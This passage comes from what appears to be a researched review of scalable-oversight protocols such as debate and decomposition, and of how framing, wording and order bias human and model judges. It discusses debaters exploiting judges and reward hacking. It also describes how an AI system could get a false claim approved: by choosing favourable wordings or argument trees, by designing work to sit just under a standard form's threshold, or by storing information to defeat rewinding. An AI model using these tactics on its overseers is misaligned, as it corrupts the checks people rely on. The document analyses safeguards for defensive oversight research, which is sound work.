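Both experiments used models from 2023, and a current model would probably write better research questions. Recchia and colleagues also stress that their results apply only to the simple protocols they tested. The participants saw the whole question and the proposed answer, so the experiments provide little evidence about judges who see only an isolated leaf. But the results suggest a demanding standard for any protocol, which is that people using it should do better than people who simply trust the model.

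### Debates in which one side used manipulative rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can change the result of a debate when the evidence stays the same. Two language models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both were told not to invent facts. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

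Liu and colleagues used 68 debates about four stories. Four were ordinary debates, and in the other 64 one side used rhetoric aimed at one of four known biases: anchoring on early information, overlooking logical fallacies, trusting jargon and preferring longer arguments. The rhetoric favoured the correct side in half of these 64 debates and the wrong side in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth.

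The rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the rhetoric from one side to the other would therefore change the result by about 17 points. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own because fewer people had judged each type. The study is good evidence that such rhetoric has some effect, but it does not show which of the four types is most dangerous.

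A majority vote would magnify a shift of 8.6 points. If rhetoric raised one side's support from 50 to 58.6 per cent, a panel of 25 independent judges would choose that side about 81 per cent of the time. Larger panels would choose it even more often, because all the judges share the shift.

The estimate applies to debates that Liu and colleagues had screened. They tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Unscreened rhetoric might have had less effect on people. But training would also select for rhetoric that works, probably much more strongly than this screening did.

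Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use these techniques, so the study did not test whether debaters would learn them in training. Experiments with model judges provide some evidence on this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment it cites, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

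Judges also seemed to favour the side that spoke first, but with only four stories, the study cannot separate this effect from differences in how hard the stories were. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60 per cent of the time in both cases. The order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap could therefore also have arisen if the stories in which it spoke first were easier to solve.

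Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified which side had used manipulative rhetoric. These participants chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it. But they answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for others who explained their verdict. However, some cases may have had clearer physical evidence than others.

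### What debate adds for people and for models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the main result for people was that their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after debate. The experiment was designed to include many people with false beliefs. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of a scientific or technological topic, such as believing that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one of the two answers, did not improve, with accuracy going from 51 to 49 per cent.

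Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Even after the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than people were, because it already knew many of the facts. People had more to learn from a debate. If a model started with the right answer, the debate could do little except persuade it to switch to a wrong one.

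The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for. The results therefore describe how debate works on average, not what happens when a debater picks the claim on which judges are easiest to mislead.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results with models. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges. In three pairs, the judge did better with debate than when it heard only the model that proposed the solution, mostly because it was less likely to accept a wrong solution. The rate of these mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

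In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this explanation is plausible. An objection is useful only if the critic knows something and the judge tests the objection. On a programming problem, the judge can work through an example that the critic claims will fail. On the liver-damage leaf, the judge can check the figures but has no comparable test of whether the risk is acceptable.

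### Rewording a model judge's instructions

If a model judge's verdict changes with the wording, an AI system in training can exploit this just as it could with a person.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 model judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item with two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw the same instruction twice, because a model can give different answers to identical text. The difference between how often its answers matched in the two cases measures the effect of the rewording.

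| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the passage that better answers a query | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company often behave alike, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the losses in the first two rows clearly exceeded 2 points, the threshold they had set for a meaningful loss. Ratings were the least stable answers. Their loss remained the largest when the five-point scale was reduced to two categories, so having more ways to change an answer doesn't fully explain it.

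Repeating the same question can make a judge look much more reliable than it is. Claude Haiku gave the same rating 99.8 per cent of the time when the instruction was identical, but only 79.2 per cent of the time when the wording changed. Among models consistent enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement on the rating task by about 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash but about 33 for Llama 3 8B.

Independent readers did not check that each pair of instructions asked for the same judgment, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real difference in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) did have people check their reworded instructions, and these readers generally agreed that they described the same task. The team then gave the instructions to both people and models, which allows a rare direct comparison. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,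 which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across different wordings, kappa was 0.80 for people and averaged 0.40 for five models. When the wording stayed the same, it was 0.89 for the models.

The size of this gap is uncertain because only ten people took part, most of the models were fairly old, and the paper gives the models' figure as 0.40 in one place and 0.24 in another. But both figures are much lower than the figure for people. The models were more stable when they judged whether an answer was correct or supported by evidence than when they judged its general quality. The similarity in meaning between two instructions did not predict how closely the verdicts would agree, so developers cannot find a safe wording just by reading the candidates.

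Subasic and colleagues' results look much worse than those in *JudgeSense* partly because kappa is a stricter measure. Suppose a judge says yes to 90 per cent of items under each of two wordings. If its two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still match 82 per cent of the time by chance. If they match 91 per cent of the time, kappa is only 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100.

A much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), compared majority verdicts over 20 runs for each wording. The majority verdicts for the two wordings differed in 5 of 20 cases. As with the two majorities on liver damage, more runs would not make them agree.

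### Order effects and cycles in model judges

When a judge compares two answers, swapping their positions should not change which one wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested this with four models, each on 1,200 pairs. When the models had to choose a winner, the least biased one picked the same position both times in 24 per cent of pairs, and the most biased one in 53 per cent. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. The most biased model may still be useful, because earlier research cited in *JudgeSense* found that position matters most when two answers are close in quality.

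Some models favour the answer shown first and others the one shown second. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order, the model chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for 1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such pairs and a much weaker preference. As with order effects in opinion surveys, a developer cannot tell which answer will benefit just from knowing that order matters.

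Better models seem to be less affected by the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping two answers changed the verdict 32 per cent of the time with a very small model and 12 to 15 per cent of the time with stronger ones. Developers can also show each pair in both orders, but order can affect how models score a single text too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that these scores shifted with the order of the possible scores on the grading form and the order of the criteria.

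Adding model judges helps less than adding people whose errors are independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small model's errors correlated at 0.94 or higher between runs. By a standard formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.94 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.94), or about 1.06 independent judges. The stronger models' errors correlated at around 0.7, which makes nine judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing different models helps somewhat, but Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading models from seven families provide only about two independent votes.

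Model judges can also have circular preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested for them by comparing three AI systems' answers to the same instruction. *ELSPR* (2025) describes significant inconsistency of this kind even in GPT-4, and adds that researchers had tried six prompts with limited success. GPT-4 is an old model, and these findings do not establish how often current judges have circular preferences.

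Even a rare cycle could matter in an automated loop that keeps a new version whenever the judge prefers it to the last. *TAME* (2026) gives an example in which versions A, B and C each score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three criteria, but in different orders. If the judge prefers whichever version is better on two of the three criteria, the loop can move from A to B to C and back to A forever, even though all three have the same average score.

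### Why models are poor stand-ins for people

So far, the wordings that affect models' answers are a poor match for those that affect people's. A developer therefore can't rely on trying different wordings on a model to find unstable leaf questions, though this would take little effort.

Some models react to framing much more strongly than people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) used language models to simulate survey respondents who had read news stories with different slants. The slants moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Simulated respondents based only on demographic information moved by 0.64 with one model and 0.45 with another. A more elaborate simulation reduced the error, but its effects were still several times larger than those in real people.

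Other models hardly react to framing. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared six models with a human sample on 16 effects from psychology experiments, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. People showed the framing effect, but none of the DeepSeek models did. In a test of whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it, all but one of the models showed the opposite of the human pattern.

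Differences between models are also large. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read more information before making a choice described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In most of them, this narrowed but did not remove the gap between the two wordings, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The paper cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

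*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interest against group interest. The models chose the option favoured by the cooperative-sounding version in 68.8 per cent of trials under one wording and 4.3 per cent under the other.

A model whose answers don't change with framing may judge some questions better than a person does. But if the protocol is meant to find out what people would accept, a developer may not learn from the model's consistent answers that people's own answers would change with the framing. A model that is more sensitive to framing than people are causes a different problem, because an AI system trained against it will learn wordings that work on the model and may have little effect on people.

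### An adversary that chooses the split

No published experiment appears to have an adversary choose the decomposition while people see only the leaf questions. The three closest human experiments each lack an important part of this setup.

| Experiment | Who wrote the material | Did the writer argue for wrong answers? | What each judge saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Human experts | Yes, for 25 false claims | One step of the argument |
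| Recchia and colleagues, with research questions | GPT-4 | Sometimes, but only by mistake | The whole question, GPT-4's answer and its research questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | Yes, on the side that accused an innocent suspect | The whole debate |

None of these writers learned from the judges' answers which subquestions to ask. All three experiments also used questions with a right answer, so they did not test a leaf like the one about liver damage.

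It isn't obvious how well people would do against such an adversary. A judge who sees only one leaf cannot notice omissions in the other leaves. But that judge is also protected from a persuasive overall story and from learning which answer the AI system is trying to get. In Liu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, every judge knew exactly what each side was arguing for and had read its whole case.

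In Ought's experiments, about a third of the false claims passed under one of its rules when a person wrote a single tree for each claim. If an AI system could write five trees for a false claim, and each had an independent one-in-three chance of passing, at least one would pass 87 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because trees for the same claim would tend to fail for similar reasons. The system would also have to predict which tree would succeed. Practice on judges' past answers would make that easier, but no experiment has yet measured by how much.

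## Safeguards and how far each one reaches

No safeguard proposed so far fully prevents framing from affecting people's answers, but several limit its effect on the final result. Irving distinguishes the full computation, in which people answer every leaf question, from the debate, which is supposed to reach the same result with less work. Systematic human bias can make the full computation wrong before the debate rules have any effect, though he thinks some rules could tolerate some kinds of error. Overseers can therefore try to get better answers from people, or restrict what AI systems can do with bad ones.

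### Several wordings and a majority vote

Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. Suppose a leaf question has a correct answer and each wording has a 30 per cent chance of leading judges to the wrong one. If five wordings err independently, the majority is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If all five share one bias, they go wrong together, and the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the same as with a single wording.

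The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which all the wordings produce the same answer half the time and independent answers the rest of the time.

| Number of wordings | Majority wrong if wordings are independent | Majority wrong in the mixed case | Majority wrong if all share one bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 18% | 30% |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 15% | 30% |

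In the mixed case, adding more wordings cannot bring the error rate below 15 per cent. Rephrasing can increase errors if most wordings mislead people, as they might when the question is whether 600 volunteers are enough. If each of five independent wordings has a 60 per cent chance of misleading judges, the majority answer is wrong 68 per cent of the time.

It is also easy to reword a question without changing its frame. "2 in 100 volunteers will be harmed" and "2 per cent of participants will suffer an injury" both count harm, so asking both mostly repeats one question. A useful set of wordings would deliberately vary the frame, but the result would then depend on the mix. If three of the five wordings count unharmed volunteers and two count harmed ones, the majorities in the liver-damage example favour acceptance by three wordings to two. Changing one of those three to count harmed volunteers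 reverses the result.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the general difficulty as aggregating correlated evidence and argues that existing protocols such as debate and recursive reward modelling have no good solution to it.

Rephrasing is more useful against a system that searches for a favourable wording. In the earlier invented example, the system raised approval of a false claim from 0.30 to 0.58 by choosing the most favourable of 20 wordings. If the overseer adds four typical wordings to the one the system chose, average approval across the five falls to about 0.36.

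Using several wordings per leaf also makes the result more robust, but only up to a point. Suppose all four leaves of the drug trial have to pass and every judge says yes. With one wording per leaf, changing one of the four answers reverses the result. With five wordings per leaf, at least three of the 20 answers have to change. But if n leaves all have to pass, the share of changed answers that the result is sure to survive stays below 1/(2n), however many wordings the overseer adds. For 100 leaves, that limit is 0.5 per cent.

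### Showing judges both frames

In 2004, the political scientist James Druckman tested whether framing effects persist when people also see the opposite frame. He used several standard problems, including the disease problem. Some participants read only one version of a problem, some read both before answering, and some discussed the problem in small groups whose members had either all read the same version or read different ones. Reading both versions, or talking to people who had read the other one, greatly reduced the framing effects and often eliminated them.

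Dennis Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that when frames compete, the result depends on how strong each one is. They first had one group of participants rate how persuasive various arguments were, then asked other people about issues such as a proposal to limit urban development. Two strong opposing frames tended to cancel out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion usually followed the strong one, and the weak one sometimes pushed people further towards the other side. A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated.

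These results support giving the opponent in a debate the right to present a rival wording. In the earlier calculation, an opponent who searched equally well brought approval of the false claim back from 0.58 to 0.30, because judges gave the two wordings equal weight. If judges gave the first wording three times as much weight as the second, approval would be 0.44. A weak reply could also backfire and leave approval above 0.58, higher than if the opponent had said nothing.

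A strong frame may also be unfair. The arguments that people found more persuasive in these experiments were not necessarily better reasons. If the false side of a debate has a vivid example and the true side has only a table of figures, competition may favour the false side even when both have equal access to the judge.

The two descriptions of liver damage are easier to balance, because one sentence can contain both figures. But when DeKay gave people complete descriptions in similar problems, a 10-point gap remained. An overseer could also let judges who read different wordings talk before they vote. AISI lists discussion between raters among the methods it would like researchers to test. The drawback is that judges who talk to each other no longer make independent errors.

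### Questioning saved copies of a debater

Cross-examination deals with ambiguous language, which was a serious problem in the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran with people. A dishonest debater could make a vague statement early on and later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. For example, a debater might falsely claim that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds fine, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

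The remedy is to save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy answers without seeing which part of the argument is now in dispute. Here the opponent would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is no, the second count is false, because only 7 is left. If the answer is yes, the two ranges overlap and the counts don't add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

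In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may be too long for anyone to write down. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't remove the problem of obfuscated arguments. In practice, a debater may evade the question, and copies of an honest debater might disagree about an obscure one. The rules also reward a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies, which could make training unstable.

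There is little evidence on cross-examination from experiments with people. AISI notes that more recent human debate experiments have left it out, and asks researchers to try to replicate its benefit. This is hard because nobody can save a copy of a human debater to question later. One substitute is to have a teammate leave the room and then answer from the debater's notes.

Cross-examination can expose a frame only when the frame relies on an ambiguity. "98 in 100 volunteers will be unharmed" is unambiguous, and every copy of the debater would explain it the same way. The opponent could get a copy to confirm that 2 in 100 will be harmed and quote that to the judge, but this only presents the competing frame. Even when cross-examination holds the debater to one meaning, the judge may give different answers under the two frames.

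### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In May 2025, Irving proposed a protocol for judges who are usually right but make mistakes in unknown places. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in an agreed distribution μ:

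Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every change Bob is allowed to make. Nobody has to know where the judge's mistakes are, because Bob will attack wherever an error would do the most damage.

The protocol could therefore protect against some framing effects. In the earlier example, judges accepted 400 of 600 studies as evidence that a drug works, but changing the template question reversed 120 of those verdicts. Suppose those 600 questions make up the whole distribution. If ε is 0.2, Bob can overwrite 120 answers, which is enough to remove the majority. Alice then loses, which seems reasonable because her argument depends on which template she used. But she would also lose when defending a true claim that 69 per cent of the studies supported, even if their verdicts never changed with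 the wording.

Bob could not write out a rule that covers every question, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob as the rule. The overseer asks the copy whether to reject a question, then resets it so that it can't adjust its choices as the debate goes on. The overseer also tests the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance which questions matter. Also, a debater with limited abilities can reject only sets of questions it can describe efficiently, so Alice might win with an argument that a better opponent would have defeated.

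Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, objected that nobody can find the right value of ε by experiment, because many of the questions people would have to judge have no known correct answer. Irving replied that more expensive judgments, such as those from larger, more expert teams with more time, are sometimes more accurate and could serve as a benchmark if μ is known. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

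Dai's objection seems right for errors in general. Irving's first answer works only where extra effort reveals the truth, and his second sets ε by how much caution is practical for developers, which may be less than they need. But part of the damage from framing can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the majority verdict changes between two wordings on 10 per cent of a set of factual yes-or-no questions. One of the two verdicts must be wrong on each of those questions, so the wordings' error rates average at least 5 per cent. The average could be higher, because both wordings can produce the same wrong verdict on the other questions.

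ε is also hard to choose when a topic makes up a small share of the questions. Suppose μ covers a million questions and 500 of them, or 0.05 per cent, concern one heart drug. If ε is 0.1 per cent, Bob can overwrite every answer about the drug, so Alice can't prove anything that depends on those answers. If ε is 0.01 per cent, she can, but the protocol doesn't protect against officials who are wrong about that drug in general. A similar worry came up in the exchange with Dai about questions of whether a computer program ever stops running. Questions about one particular program are a tiny share of these, so Bob could reject every answer that would help Alice.

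### Rewinding the AI system

Cross-examination and Irving's protocol both rely on returning an AI system to an earlier state. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* uses the same ability in a protocol with a single untrusted prover. Suppose the prover has reported how people judged thousands of studies. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks about one study, restores the saved state and asks about another. The prover doesn't remember the first question when it answers the second, so its answers are effectively fixed in advance and it cannot adapt them to what the verifier has already checked.

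This means that checking a robust result takes very little work. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a small model that guessed a digit from six visible pixels, and the result was the majority verdict over many guesses. The largest computation used about 67 million guesses, but the verifier typically had to check only 80. The test used images whose majorities were fairly robust, so it doesn't show how often results would be robust in real tasks. For a simple majority like this, the verifier could also have sampled some guesses without the prover's help. The protocol is more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers.

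The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, a prover that can save a file or send a message could keep a record of the earlier question. Any overseer who relies on rewinding therefore has to control the prover's whole environment.

Rewinding does nothing about order effects or framing in the judge. The mathematics defines the judge as a fixed function whose answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions, but people's answers can, as the polls about Clinton and Gore showed. An overseer can't rewind an official, though giving each question to a new official is a rough substitute. If the judge is a model, the overseer can restore it before each question, which removes the influence of earlier questions but not the influence of the current question's wording.

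### Separate question writers and random order

The most direct way to stop an AI system from choosing favourable questions is to have someone else write them. A regulator could use standard questions, fixed before anyone sees the application. Or it could approve a pool of wordings and draw one at random after the system has committed to an answer. In the example with the false claim, a random draw brings expected approval back to 0.30, however well the system can predict judges' reactions.

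Fixed questions can miss whatever is unusual about a case, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that officials may not notice the gap. The system can also adapt its work to a standard form. If the form asks whether more than 2 per cent of volunteers will suffer liver damage, the system can try to get approval by designing trials that keep the rate just below 2 per cent, or that move the risk to an organ the form omits.

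A second AI system, whose reward does not depend on the verdict, could write the questions for each case. But it may favour the same wordings as the first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. The system under review also usually selects much of the evidence, whoever writes the questions.

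Randomizing the order of the questions is a simpler safeguard. If Gallup had combined the two groups in its Clinton–Gore poll, the result would have been 53.5 per cent trusting Clinton and 64 per cent trusting Gore. That gap of 10.5 points lies between the gaps of 18 and 3 points that the two orders produced. Nobody could have shifted the combined result by choosing the order, but it is not necessarily people's true opinion.

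Randomising the order turns a bias into noise, and averaging out that noise takes many judges. In the earlier example of a three-part application, two of the six possible orders led to approval. If every official reacted the same way and each received a random order, the application would be approved 33 per cent of the time by one official, 26 per cent by a majority of three, and 9 per cent by a majority of 15. Shuffling also has limited use in amplification, where later questions often depend on earlier answers.

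### Approving the combined result

Better leaf questions don't help when the parts are acceptable but the total is not. There is strong evidence that showing people the total helps, at least for gambles. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments, very few people chose the dominated combination once they saw the combined results. An overseer could add up the effects of all the chosen options and ask the official to approve the total before anyone carries out the plan. Showing at least one alternative would also help, since a plan may look reasonable until the official sees a better one.

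The closest existing method for an argument too large for anyone to read is the extra question that Barnes and Christiano added to each round of debate. It lets a judge consider how a few parts fit together without looking at the whole tree, but it doesn't catch every conflict. If the three blood tests that together exceed the safe limit are in different branches, and a judge at the top sees only that each test was reported safe, the judge can't add up the amounts.

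The final question also brings back framing, because somebody has to summarise the plan, and a summary can describe lives saved or lives lost. If the AI system writes the summary, it gains another chance to influence the judge.

The overseer also has to decide what happens when the judge accepts every part but rejects the whole, or the reverse. Treating the final review as a veto is cautious, because it can block a plan but never rescue one that has failed a leaf. But it also blocks some good plans. In the earlier example, judges who were right about each of four leaves with probability 0.9 approved a sound trial 66 per cent of the time. Adding a final review that is right with probability 0.9, independently of the leaves, would reduce that to 59 per cent.

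### Returning no verdict

An overseer could also test each leaf in two frames, with a separate panel for each, and refuse to rule if the majorities disagree. The main advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide which frame is correct. There seem to be no experiments on it in AI oversight. If 70 per cent of people would accept the liver risk in one frame and 40 per cent in the other, two panels of 25 would disagree about 83 per cent of the time. About 15 per cent of the time, both panels would accept the risk by chance, and the overseer would miss the instability.

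Small panels also produce false alarms. Suppose 60 per cent of officials accept a risk under either wording, so the frame has no effect. Two panels of 25 would still reach different majorities about 26 per cent of the time. If all four leaves were like this, the protocol would produce a verdict on every leaf only 30 per cent of the time. With panels of 101, false alarms fall to about 4 per cent per leaf, but each leaf needs 202 judgments. Overseers could save effort by testing only the leaves that would change the result.

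A protocol that sometimes ends without a ruling must also specify how to reward the debaters when that happens. If the outcome counts as a draw, a debater who expects to lose has a reason to look for a wording that reverses the judge's answer. Penalising whoever introduced the unstable question would discourage debaters from building arguments on such questions, but it would be unfair to an honest debater when the case really depends on how much liver damage is acceptable.

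### True claims that the safeguards reject

Several of these safeguards reject some true claims along with the false ones. An argument can survive Bob's changes, a spot check of a few answers or a test in several frames only if it doesn't depend heavily on any small set of judgments, but many sound arguments do. One false step can make a whole mathematical proof fail, and a drug trial should probably not go ahead if even one of its essential safety requirements isn't met.

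Barnes and Christiano reached a similar conclusion from the research on obfuscated arguments. They think debate can support only arguments that are small enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They also believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. For example, an experienced doctor may rightly be 90 per cent sure, based on thousands of earlier patients, that a drug is causing a patient's symptoms. But an argument that laid out this reasoning in steps a layperson could check might be enormous, and the doctor might not be able to find a mistake in it.

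Rejecting some true claims is often sensible when a false approval would be dangerous. But it also does harm, since patients may wait longer for a useful drug and developers may switch to a less careful method that gives more answers. Irving suggests raising ε until progress suffers and then lowering it, which makes this conflict explicit. If competitors use weaker protection, developers will be under pressure to lower ε further.

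Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Otherwise, overseers would have to trust what models have learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate. Skipping these checks would avoid some fragile chains of leaf questions, but overseers would then need another reason to trust the model. If the training data came from people's judgments, framing could already have affected what the model learned.

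Little is known about how much protection these safeguards give with human judges. AISI wants experiments on how people respond to small perturbations, because it may be impossible to prove that the protocols are stable. It also wants to test prover-estimator debate with people, since the guarantee for that protocol depends on stability. AISI's separate programme on systematic human error assumes that someone could in principle know the quality of each AI output, which may not be true for the liver-damage leaf.
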